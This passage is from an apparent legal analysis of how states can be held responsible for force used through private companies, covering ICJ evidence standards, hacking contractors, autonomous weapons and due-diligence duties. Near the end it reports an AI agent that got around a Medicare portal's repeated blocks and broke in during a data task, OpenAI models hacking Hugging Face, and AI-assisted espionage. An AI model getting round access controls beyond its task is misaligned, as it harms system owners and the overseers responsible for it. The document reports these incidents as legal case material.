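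The Court has not applied these labels consistently. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, found that the judges demand stronger evidence for grave charges, such as genocide or the unlawful use of force, than for others, but seldom explain their choice of standard. She thinks they are protecting states' interests and reputations. In Congo's case against Uganda, the Court found "ample and persuasive" evidence that Ugandan officers and soldiers had looted Congolese resources, but not enough evidence that looting was government policy. Uganda was still responsible because its army is a state organ. If the looters had been contractors outside the army, the claim could have failed for lack of evidence of a government policy.

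A claimant may therefore do better to allege a less serious breach, such as a failure to take precautions, than to allege aggression or genocide. But the Court can hear only disputes that both states have agreed to submit to it, often through a clause in a particular treaty. Bosnia relied on the Genocide Convention alone, so it could not bring a claim for war crimes instead.

The judges in Bosnia's case also ranked the documents before them, which gives some idea of how they would treat evidence about a company. They found the Yugoslavia tribunal's findings highly persuasive when these followed a full trial, but gave no weight to the fact that a prosecutor had charged somebody. They gave considerable authority to a United Nations report on the fall of Srebrenica because its writers were independent and had used archives and interviews. In general, the judges looked at whether a source was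 neutral, how its writers had gathered the information, and whether a statement went against the speaker's interests.

### When the other state holds the evidence

The Court has been more lenient when a claimant could not reach the evidence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines off the Albanian coast, and 44 officers and men died. Britain made little attempt to prove that Albania had laid the mines itself. It argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and called a witness who had seen mines being loaded onto Yugoslav ships. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (1949) held that this evidence was not enough to prove such a grave charge, and it never established who had laid the mines.

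Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court agreed, though it held that a state's control of its territory alone neither proves that the state knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. Because that control often keeps the injured state from getting direct proof, the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

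The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania kept a close watch on the strait and had fired on passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts calculated that laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. In the experts' test on a moonless night, observers at an Albanian look-out post clearly saw and heard a blacked-out motor ship. Albania also did not open an investigation after the explosions. The judges ruled against Albania by eleven votes to five.

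This reasoning would help a claimant against a state that hosts a company's training camp or control room, since outsiders cannot inspect either. It would help less against a state that hired the company through firms elsewhere, because the records would be in countries that are not party to the case. The judges also inferred only that Albania knew about the minefield. Knowing about a company's plans would not satisfy Article 8, which requires a claimant to show instructions, direction or control.

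States have faced few consequences in court for withholding documents. Britain refused to hand over the naval orders for its ships' passage, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion. The Court also did not shift the burden of proof to Serbia over its blacked-out records. Bills notes that the Court has no compulsory powers of investigation and depends on the parties' cooperation.

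### Looking behind a company

A shell company is a registered firm that may have a bank account but has no real business. Its registration identifies the state under whose law it exists, and a share register may identify its owners. Neither record shows who gave the company's staff their orders. A ministry can direct a company in which it holds no shares, and a state-owned company can act for commercial reasons.

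Lawyers call the legal separation between a company and its owners the corporate veil. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company. The International Court of Justice accepted that judges may look behind the veil in some circumstances, for example to prevent fraud or the evasion of legal obligations. It found no such circumstances and held that Belgium could not bring the claim. The International Law Commission relied on the judgment in its commentary on Article 8, where it treated companies as separate from the state unless the separation is a mere device for fraud or evasion.

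A company that a ministry set up only to hide its own bombing campaign would be a good candidate for this exception, and perhaps for the complete dependence test as well. But a claimant can often avoid the question by relying on Article 8, which does not require a court to disregard the company's separate existence. The test is whether officials told the company what to do, even if the instruction passed through several firms.

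Each extra company between a state and the people who use force adds another link for a claimant to prove. Suppose four links connect a ministry to the people who carried out a strike, and the claimant can show each with 90 per cent confidence. If the links are independent, the whole chain is about 66 per cent likely (0.9⁴). That would satisfy a court that required the claim to be more likely than not, but not one that required fully conclusive evidence. With seven links, the figure falls below 50 per cent. Judges do not calculate this way, but the arithmetic shows why extra companies are useful to a state that wants to hide its role. One good document, such as a record of a payment from the ministry straight to the fighters, could remove the need to prove several links.

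### The Colombian fighters in Sudan

Since April 2023 Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation. The US Treasury says hundreds of former Colombian soldiers have gone to Sudan to fight alongside the RSF. In December 2025 it imposed sanctions on four people and four companies for recruiting them. It named Álvaro Quijano, a retired Colombian officer based in the United Arab Emirates; A4SI, a Bogotá employment agency he had helped found; and a Panamanian firm that handled contracts and money for the agency. Colombian journalists had earlier reported that recruits were hired to work for an Emirati security company. The Treasury did not accuse the Emirati government of directing the network.

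In January 2024, United Nations experts who monitor the sanctions on Darfur, in western Sudan, said there were credible allegations that arms were reaching the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) on flights from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) through Chad. The UAE said its flights carried humanitarian aid, and it denies backing the RSF.

For a court, the evidence becomes thinner at each step towards the Emirati government:

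| Link in the chain | Public evidence | What a claimant would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Colombians fought for the RSF | US Treasury findings and press interviews | Proof that they took part in the attack at issue |
| A Bogotá agency recruited them | US Treasury findings | Contracts and payment records that a court could check |
| An Emirati company hired the recruits | Press reports | The company's agreement with the agency |
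| Emirati officials told the company to send them | No finding by the Treasury | An order, a payment from state funds or a witness |
| Officials directed the fighters in the attack | No finding by the Treasury | Evidence of who commanded them that day |

A sanctions notice is more like an indictment than a judgment. One government decides on it without having to publish its evidence, and the people it names don't get a hearing first. The UN experts' report would probably carry more weight because the experts are independent, but its allegations could be credible and still unproved.

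The last two rows also concern different conduct. If Emirati officials told a company to recruit fighters, the recruitment would be the UAE's act and might breach its duty not to intervene in Sudan. That alone would not make killings by the fighters the UAE's acts. If the recruits took their orders from RSF commanders, a claimant would need to show that the UAE had effective control of the operation in which the killings took place, and recruitment contracts would not prove that.

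### Why *Sudan v. UAE* did not test the facts

Sudan sued the UAE on 5 March 2025, alleging that its support for the RSF breached the Genocide Convention. The claim concerned attacks on the Masalit, who live mainly in West Darfur, where the worst massacres took place in 2023. According to the Treasury, the Colombians began arriving in September 2024, so the companies that recruited them might have played only a small part in the case even if it had gone ahead.

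Sudan also asked for urgent orders. At first it wanted the UAE to ensure that any armed units the UAE "directed or supported" did not commit genocide. A month later, before the hearing, it asked instead that the UAE refrain from complicity. The second request was easier to defend legally because a state can be complicit in the crimes of people it does not control, although Sudan would probably have had to show that the UAE at least knew what the killers intended.

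The judges did not rule on any of this. The Genocide Convention lets one party sue another before the International Court of Justice, but the UAE made a reservation to that clause when it joined in 2005. Sudan argued that the reservation was too vague to exclude the Court's jurisdiction, and that if it did exclude it, the reservation was invalid because it defeated the purpose of the Convention. The Court rejected both arguments on 5 May 2025. It found that the reservation was clear, that Sudan had not objected to it, and that it affected only how disputes are settled, not the duty to refrain from genocide.

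The judges refused the urgent orders by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from the Court's list by nine votes to seven. According to The National's *UAE welcomes ICJ ruling to dismiss Sudan case* (2025), the Emirati foreign ministry said that the Court had not struck out a case at such an early stage for 25 years. CILJ's *Removing Sudan v UAE from the ICJ's General List* explains that Judge Yusuf, who dissented, found nothing in the Court's Statute or rules that allowed it to remove a case at that stage. He objected that Sudan had lost the chance to argue jurisdiction in full.

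The UAE cannot cite the ruling as a finding that it did not support the RSF. The judges said they could not take a position on the merits, and that states remain responsible for breaches whether or not they accept the Court's jurisdiction. Still, no judge will examine the contracts or flight records in this case. The suit against Mali over Wagner's killings could begin because Mali had accepted the African Court's power to hear it, so a state's consent can matter as much as the evidence against it.

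### Hackers for hire

In cyber operations the first problem is often to find out whose computers were involved. Chen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of attribution, which news reports tend to run together:

- **Technical attribution** traces an operation to particular computers, methods or people by forensic work.
- **Political attribution** is a government's public accusation, which may rest on secret intelligence.
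- **Legal attribution** treats the conduct as a state's act under the rules in the Articles.

A government can make an accusation without meeting any legal test, and a correct forensic finding may not show who hired the hacker. Chen and colleagues note that only legal attribution can support countermeasures.

The US case against i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, shows how much the second problem can matter. In March 2025 prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, alleging that the company sometimes broke into computers at the request of Chinese ministries, and at other times did so on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data for sale. It allegedly charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox.

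If the allegations are true, the hacks on request would be China's acts under Article 8, because officials had asked for them. The speculative hacks are different because no official had given instructions beforehand. A ministry that buys stolen data benefits from the theft, but Chen and colleagues write that passive benefit is not adoption under Article 11. A standing offer to buy any data stolen from a particular foreign ministry would fall between these cases, and a claimant could argue that it was an instruction. The firm's price list alone would not settle the matter.

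In August 2025, security agencies from thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, published an advisory about intrusions into telecommunications and other networks worldwide. It named three Chinese companies that the agencies said supplied products and services to China's military and intelligence services. That is evidence of a business relationship with the state, but it does not by itself show that an official ordered a given intrusion or that the named companies carried it out. China rejects such accusations.

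Three months later, Anthropic reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign that used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind the attacks, but did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check this.

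Claude's large share of the work makes little difference to attribution. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so there was human conduct to attribute. A claimant would have more trouble proving who those people were and who employed them. Anthropic could see what the users typed and what Claude did in response, but a user's instructions to a model seldom name the official who commissioned the work.

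Even successful attribution would rarely show that a state had used force. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, notes that governments increasingly judge cyber operations by whether their effects resemble those of a conventional attack, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying emails has no such effects. No general rule of international law forbids spying as such, and states disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty. Cases of email theft therefore mainly show how hard it is to prove a contractor's link to a state. The legal position would be different if a contractor used the same access to cut a hospital's power.

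### Where European and Chinese lawyers differ

Hacking disputes seldom reach a court, so much depends on what a government must be able to prove before it accuses or retaliates. The European and Chinese members of Chen's group agreed that the burden of proof does not pass to a state merely because an attack came from computers on its territory. They also found that no government which had published a legal position on the subject accepted a duty to disclose its evidence when it accused another state. They disagreed on several other points:

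| Issue | European team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof outside court | The accuser should support its claim, but the burden in the strict sense exists only before a court or similar body | The injured state generally has to produce the evidence, as it would in court |
| Certainty needed before countermeasures or self-defence | No fixed standard, but a state that gets it wrong may itself break the law | The evidence must meet some threshold, though this may be hard to define |
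| Evidence gathered unlawfully | A state may rely on it, but is responsible for how it obtained it | A state should in principle not use it to accuse or retaliate |

The last disagreement matters most for companies. To find out who hired a group of hackers, a government may have to break into a company's network, which could violate another state's sovereignty. The Corfu Channel case gives some support to the European view. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait against Albania's wishes and recovered mines, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, but it still relied on the results.

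The Chinese team can answer that a court weighed that evidence after hearing both sides. A government that retaliates based on secret files is judging its own case, and the accused state may never learn what the files contain. But a ban on secret evidence would favour governments that work through companies on their own soil, where nobody else can lawfully search. A reasonable rule would let a government use secret evidence but expect it to disclose more as the planned response becomes more serious. This fits the sliding scale that Chen and colleagues say most writers favour.

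### What logs and approvals could prove

A person can forget or lie about an order, but a drone or an AI agent may keep a detailed record of what it did. Malik and colleagues set out a scheme with three levels of attribution for autonomous cyber weapons, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Technical:** which state's system acted. The evidence is forensic, such as reused code or infrastructure.
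- **Operational:** who configured and activated the system. The evidence is a record of the decision to deploy it.
- **Command:** who authorised the deployment, and whether that person knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out.

A finding at one level does not establish the others. Malik and colleagues consider the technical level satisfied for NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017, because its code and infrastructure matched those of earlier Russian operations. For Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, they find the technical evidence strong but know of no public document that names the unit or commander who authorised the attack.

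Their NotPetya finding relies on an American indictment, but the International Court of Justice would want the forensic evidence itself. The command level also uses a test from the criminal law on commanders, and a claimant should not have to meet that test to attribute an operation to the state.

The scheme works best when a military unit launches the system, because the operational record then leads straight to a state organ. If a company launches it, the same record may lead only to one of the company's managers. The claimant still needs something that connects the manager to an official. Different records would help with different parts of that case:

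| Record | What it could help to prove | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight or system log | When and where the machine acted, and on what software | The company or manufacturer |
| Prompts and model outputs | What the operator asked for and what the software proposed | The AI supplier, or whoever runs the model |
| Target profile and settings | Whether the strike fell within someone's instructions | The company, and the ministry if it approved them |
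| Deployment approval | Who authorised the operation | The ministry or the company |
| Contract and payments | Who hired whom, and for what | The parties and their banks |

In the invented case of the company whose drones hit a minibus on a rebel supply road after a software update, the system log could show that staff installed the update in the afternoon and released the drones that night. That would be good evidence of carelessness, but it would not connect the ministry to the strike. An official's signature on that night's release would connect it, even if the log had disappeared.

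Logs are also less useful if the machine's reasoning is opaque. Marques argues that when nobody can reconstruct an intention, international law should rely on effects, causation and what was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. The most important documents might then be the test results that officials saw before they approved a weapon. This approach would help prove a breach of a rule that does not require intent, but not genocide, which does. It also would not show that a company was acting for a state.

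Access to a log matters as much as its existence. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* scores state cyber operations for human control, and gives full marks for auditing only if someone outside the unit that deployed the system can review a record of each action. It gives Stuxnet 0.3 out of 1, though the scores are illustrative estimates from public information.

Anyone holding the evidence might refuse to hand it over. A shell company can dissolve and delete its files, an AI supplier may be in a country that will not compel it to disclose evidence, and a ministry can plead national security. The supplier may also have no evidence to disclose. Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude because they used it through Anthropic's service, but it could not see the Pentagon's prompts once the military had installed the model.

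Even national parliaments often cannot see the approvals. Malik and colleagues examined the oversight committees of six democracies. Australia's may not review particular operations, and Britain's may review an operation only once the prime minister agrees that it is over. France's cannot see the government's instructions for current operations, and Germany's does not cover the armed forces' cyber units. By their count, at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the approval for a particular autonomous operation while it was under way. The U.S. military, however, reports its own cyber operations to Congress in quarterly briefings rather than individually.

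Using a company can make secrecy harder, though, because a ministry does not control a contractor's disgruntled employees, bank or software supplier the way it controls its own archive. Much of what outsiders know about i-Soon comes from internal files, including contracts and staff chat messages, that somebody posted online in February 2024, a year before the American charges.

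## What does a state owe when the company's acts are not its own?

A claimant who cannot connect an official to a company's strike may still have a claim over the officials' own conduct, such as letting the company operate from the state's territory, ignoring a warning or selling the weapons. Officials are state organs under Article 4, so attribution is seldom in dispute. The parties argue instead about which duty bound the state, what it knew and what it could have done. The ILC Articles contain no general duty of due diligence, so a claimant has to find one in a treaty or in custom, and each such duty applies under its own conditions.

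### Harm launched from a state's territory

Albania's breach in the Corfu Channel case was its failure to warn ships about the mines, whoever had laid them. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the judges' three grounds for the duty to warn: basic humanity, ships' freedom to use the sea, and the rule that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

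The International Court of Justice also considered whether Albania had time to warn the British ships. If the mines had been laid at the last possible moment, a general notice to shipping might have come too late. But an Albanian look-out reported the ships at 1 p.m. and the first explosion came at 2.53 p.m., so the authorities had almost two hours to warn them.

The same rule could apply to a state that hosts a company's drone control room. If the state knows that the company is using the room to attack a neighbour unlawfully, it would have to take reasonable steps to stop the attacks or at least warn the neighbour. It is less clear that the rule applies to a state where the company is only registered, if the drones, pilots and servers are all elsewhere.

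A state's duty also depends on its ability to act. When Congo sued Uganda, Uganda counterclaimed that Congo, when it was still called Zaire, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its soil. The Court rejected that part of the counterclaim in 2005. The rebels had operated in remote mountains where the central government was almost absent, and the judges did not accept that inaction there amounted to toleration. A government that has lost control of a region may therefore have a defence if a company trains fighters there, but a government that invited the company will find it harder to argue that it was too weak to act.

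### Preventing genocide

A state's duty to prevent genocide extends beyond its own territory. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court held in 2007 that the duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much it has to do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with its distance from the events and its political and other links to those people.

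Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serb army than any other government. The Court accepted that Belgrade might not have known of the plan to kill the men of Srebrenica, which the army's leaders settled on only after taking the town. That was one reason the Court rejected the claim of complicity, which requires at least knowledge of the killers' intent. But Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk, and Serbia could not show that it had tried to avert it. The Court found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide.

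Serbia argued that it could not have stopped the killings. The judges held that this was irrelevant to the breach, because several states acting together might succeed even if one alone would fail.

A state that pays a company can influence it by withholding money, recalling equipment or cancelling the contract. If the company's fighters were about to commit genocide, the state would have to use that influence even if it had no control over operations. But this duty covers only genocide, so most unlawful strikes by contractors would fall outside it, and a state breaches it only if genocide takes place.

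### Arming, paying and helping

Some support for armed groups is unlawful in itself. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that arming and training the contras was a use of force against Nicaragua. Funding them was not, but it still broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. By analogy, a state that gives a company armed drones to attack a neighbouring state may violate the ban on force, while one that only funds the company may violate the rule against intervention. Neither rule protects victims whose own government invited the company.

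Article 16 could make the United States responsible for helping Haiti, but only if the United States knew what made the act wrongful and meant to facilitate it. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the help must also have contributed significantly to the act, though it need not have been essential.

Article 16 covers help to "another State" because the helper's responsibility depends on another's breach of international law. A company is not generally bound by the rules on the use of force between states, so if it bombs a village across a border, it may commit no internationally wrongful act for a government to assist. The Commission left this gap in the general rule, though particular rules may fill it. The Genocide Convention, for example, bans complicity in genocide whoever commits it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice looked to Article 16 for guidance on that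 ban, although the Bosnian Serbs were not a state.

Because of this gap, a state's responsibility under Article 16 for the same assistance can depend, oddly, on who the company is working for. Suppose a ministry sends a company satellite pictures of a district, knowing that the company bombs houses there without checking who is inside. If the company is working for the local government under a lawful contract, its strikes are probably that government's acts under Article 5, and the ministry may be responsible under Article 16 for assisting them. If the company is working for a mining firm or for itself, Article 16 does not apply.

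### Ensuring respect for humanitarian law

Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions may narrow the gap because it obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions in all circumstances. The International Court of Justice relied on this duty in the Nicaragua case when it held that the United States must not encourage the contras to violate the basic rules for civil wars.

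Lawyers agree that a state must make its own forces comply with the law of war, and few would dispute that it must do something about contractors it sends into a war. They disagree about whether it has a duty to restrain other parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross maintains that states must use whatever influence they reasonably can to stop violations by other parties to a conflict. The United States accepts that it must not encourage violations, but denies any general legal duty to prevent violations by parties it does not control. If a ministry sent satellite pictures to a company fighting in a war, the Red Cross's view would require it to stop once it knew of unlawful attacks, while under the American view a claimant would have to show that the pictures encouraged the attacks.

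The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 contains more specific duties, which cover transfers to companies as well as governments. A party may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. If that ban does not apply, the party must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the export if the risk is overriding.

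The treaty has large gaps. It lists categories such as combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, and their parts, but does not regulate military services. It would be hard to argue that the list covers targeting software sold alone, or a small commercial drone that the buyer later fits with explosives. The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it, so a claimant could not rely on it against the American licence that allowed Vectus to sell its services in Haiti. The treaty also requires parties to take care only when they authorise the export. It encourages them to reassess if they learn something new, but does not expressly require it.

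Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice for urgent orders against Germany over its arms exports to Israel. The court declined in April 2024, partly because Germany had already reduced the exports. But it reminded all states of their duties when transferring arms to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk that the arms would be used to violate international law.

### Protecting the right to life

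Human rights treaties require states to protect people from private violence as well as to refrain from killing them. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, and whether they failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. In later cases the court has also considered risks to the general public. Police who learn that a company plans to fly explosive drones over a crowded district must therefore take reasonable measures before anyone is killed.

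The state must also investigate suspicious killings. This duty helps families in places like Haiti, where they may not know who flew the drone. They need only show that the circumstances of the death required an inquiry and that the authorities did not conduct an adequate one.

In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that a state which authorises private bodies to use lethal force must strictly limit their powers and supervise them. It also said that states should regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad. The Committee's opinions are influential but do not bind states, and the United States rejects the view that the treaty applies outside its territory.

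Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, although scientists disagree about how likely that is. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. If courts accepted this argument for autonomous weapons, a state could not excuse its inaction by saying nobody had yet proved the weapons unsafe. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is disputed. The *Osman* test also requires a far more definite danger.

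### An occupier's duty of vigilance

An occupying state has the heaviest of these duties. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in north-eastern Congo, and had to protect the people there from violence by anyone. Uganda was therefore responsible for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by rebel groups acting on their own account, even though their conduct was not attributable to it.

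The effect became clear when the judges set reparations in February 2022. For injuries in Ituri, they put the burden of proof on Uganda, which had to show that a particular injury had not resulted from its failure as an occupier. Normally the claimant must prove this link. The Court awarded Congo $325 million for the whole case:

| Type of damage | Award |
|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries, displacement and other harm to people | $225 million |
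| Damage to property | $40 million |
| Loss of natural resources | $60 million |

Congo received about 3 per cent of the more than $11 billion it had claimed. It had alleged 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges thought the evidence suggested that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000. They fixed global sums because neither side could document individual losses.

This rule would make it easier to obtain compensation for a military company's killings in a district occupied by a state's troops. A state that pays for strikes from abroad without holding territory has no duty under it.

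### Contracting, territorial and home states

The Montreux Document sorts existing duties by a state's relationship to the company. All three kinds of state must ensure respect for humanitarian law "within their power", so a state with more influence over the company has to do more:

| State | What it must do | Main obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting | Make sure the company's staff know the law and have training in it, try to prevent violations and act on those that occur | It can arrange to receive few reports |
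| Territorial | Protect everyone on its territory from unlawful killing and investigate deaths | It may lack control of the area, or may want the strikes |
| Home | Not assist violations, and use its laws to prevent and punish them | States dispute how far its human rights duties extend abroad, and the company can move |

The contracting state usually has the most direct influence because it can stop paying. Hiring a company does not relieve it of its own obligations, and it cannot lawfully hand over tasks that humanitarian law assigns to state agents, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. The territorial state has local police and hospitals, so it will often learn of deaths first. The home state may know little about a company's operations abroad unless its law requires licences and reports.

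One government may hold two of these roles at once. The United States was both the home state and the contracting state of Blackwater's guards in Iraq. Haiti is both the contracting and the territorial state for Vectus's operations there, and cannot plausibly claim to have had no influence over them.

### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. It found that a state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence by not regulating the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. Some governments had argued that private emissions could not make a state responsible, but the court answered that the issue is the state's own conduct. It listed granting exploration licences and fossil fuel subsidies among the kinds of conduct that could amount to a wrongful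 act.

A lawyer could make the same argument about a government that licenses or subsidises a military company. The claimant would challenge the decision to license and the failure to supervise, so would not need to prove that an official directed a strike. The judges also called the due diligence standard for climate harm stringent, and said it requires attention to scientific information, risk assessment and a precautionary approach. That would count against a ministry that licensed autonomous drones without looking at their error rates.

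The comparison has limits, because the Court was applying climate treaties and the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Governments have developed that duty over decades, and with so much shared science they can hardly claim they didn't know about the harm. No comparable agreement exists on how states must regulate military services. The two subjects do have a common root, since the Court's earlier judgment about pulp mills on the Uruguay River traced the environmental duty to the Corfu Channel case. The opinion is not binding, but it is good authority for treating a failure to regulate private actors as a state's own wrongful act.

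### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows what such a claim would need when no state appears to have ordered the act. In June 2026 an AI agent made by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published in September, attributed the access to internal training and evaluation. The intrusion was not a use of force, and nothing published so far points to an instruction from the US government.

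According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to find information on public medicine spending, and it got around the portal's repeated blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, reports that the agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

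The documents allow a fairly exact chronology, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
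| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |

Australia waited 83 days for its first notice, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable.

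The Corfu rule binds states, so a claim against OpenAI would have to rely on some other law. To use the rule against the United States, Australia would first have to show that it applies online. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory, including against malfunctions. The word "arguably" is justified because states disagree about such a duty. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful cyber operation from its territory if it knows of the operation and can stop it. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to establish a general duty of due diligence, and Britain expressed similar doubts about a specific rule for cyberspace.

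Australia would also need evidence that American officials knew, or must have known, that OpenAI's agents were likely to break into foreign systems. This would be difficult to prove, because the breach lasted about an hour and OpenAI itself seems not to have noticed it for weeks. Australia might point to another incident, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI did not notice that intrusion until well after the FBI had been alerted.

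The FBI's knowledge would matter only if it came early enough. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published its notice about Hugging Face on 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare breach. A warning that reached Washington in July cannot prove that the United States neglected a known risk in June. But it could support a claim about a later breach, because each incident makes the next easier to foresee. Just Security notes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and that agents' unpredictable behaviour can make foreseeability harder to show.

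Australia could instead argue that the United States should have warned it, as Albania should have warned the British ships. That claim would depend on whether American officials learned of the Medicare breach before 10 September, and no public evidence shows that they did.

Australia would then have to identify a reasonable measure that the United States neglected, such as requiring companies to contain agents during tests or to report incidents promptly. It would also have to show enough harm, since many supporters of a cyber due diligence rule limit it to serious consequences, and a breach of non-sensitive statistics might not qualify. If the claim succeeded, the United States would probably owe an apology, a promise of better supervision, and the cost of the forensic work. Australia could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without US consent.

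So far Australia has focused on the company and domestic law. Albanese set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties". A national regulator can fine a company without proving what the US government knew.

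### Do these duties deter responsibility laundering?

The duties would discourage a state from hiding behind a company if the state risked about as much liability for ignoring the company's crimes as for ordering them. It usually risks less, because the claimant has to prove the state's knowledge and may recover little.

How far ignorance protects a state depends on the duty. Article 16 and the strict ban in the Arms Trade Treaty require knowledge, so a state that arranges not to learn what a company does has some protection. The duties to prevent genocide and protect life also cover what a state should have known, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence. An occupier must be vigilant, so it has to find out what the company is doing. A state that arms a company to attack a neighbour cannot claim that it did not know what it supplied.

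Compensation depends on whether the state could have prevented the harm. Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent genocide, but no money for that breach, because the judges could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the killings. Albania was ordered to pay £843,947, the full value of the British claim, although someone else may have laid the mines. A warning would have kept the ships out of the minefield, so Albania's silence was clearly linked to the damage. Britain received no money until a settlement in the 1990s.

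A state that hires a company is often closer to Albania's position, because cancelling the contract may stop the strikes. Suppose that a company's drones unlawfully kill 60 civilians in a month, and that hospital reports reach the ministry on the fifth day. The ministry does nothing, although the contract allows it to halt flights within 24 hours. If 12 of the victims had died by the end of the sixth day, a claimant could seek compensation for the other 48, or 80 per cent of what it could seek if every strike were attributed to the state.

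If the ministry told the company not to send reports and never contacted a hospital, the claimant would have to show that the ministry should have known. A judge applying the right to life would probably accept this argument, since a government that authorises lethal force must supervise it. A claim under Article 16, if the article applied at all, might fail for lack of knowledge.

Governments care whether they are held responsible for killing or only for failing to prevent it, as well as how much they must pay. After 2007, Serbia's lawyers could say that the Court had cleared their country of committing genocide, even though Serbia had failed to prevent one. A sponsor that expects a finding of negligence at worst, years later and perhaps without compensation, may still think it worth hiring a company. These duties are more likely to influence a ministry that can switch off the drones and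 already has the casualty reports on file.

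## What changes to the law are proposed?

Scholars, United Nations experts and campaigners have proposed changes that would discourage states from using force through companies, each addressing a different weakness in the present rules. Governments are also discussing the ILC Articles, private military companies and autonomous weapons in three separate UN processes. None of these was set up specifically to deal with companies that use autonomous weapons for states.

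### A looser control test for companies

The International Court of Justice could apply the overall control test to any company with a chain of command, as the Tadić judges applied it to the Bosnian Serb army. This would help a claimant who can show that a ministry paid for and helped plan a campaign, but not that it ordered a particular strike. Antonio Cassese, one of the Tadić judges, defended the test after the Court rejected it in 2007. Zigane favours it for armed groups that use AI.

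States could agree by treaty on a looser attribution test for military companies, leaving Article 8 as it is and without waiting for the Court to change its position. In the same 2007 judgment, the Court held that the rules on attribution are the same for every kind of wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

A special rule for companies would be easy to avoid, though. A state could give the same money, weapons and advice to a militia, and the claimant would again have to prove effective control. Extending the rule to every armed group would prevent this, but it would also cover partners whom governments openly support. The United States armed and paid Kurdish-led forces in Syria and planned operations with them against Islamic State. Under the overall control test, it would probably have been responsible for any unlawful killings by those forces in the campaign, even ones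 that American officers had forbidden. Governments with partners like this are unlikely to accept the extension.

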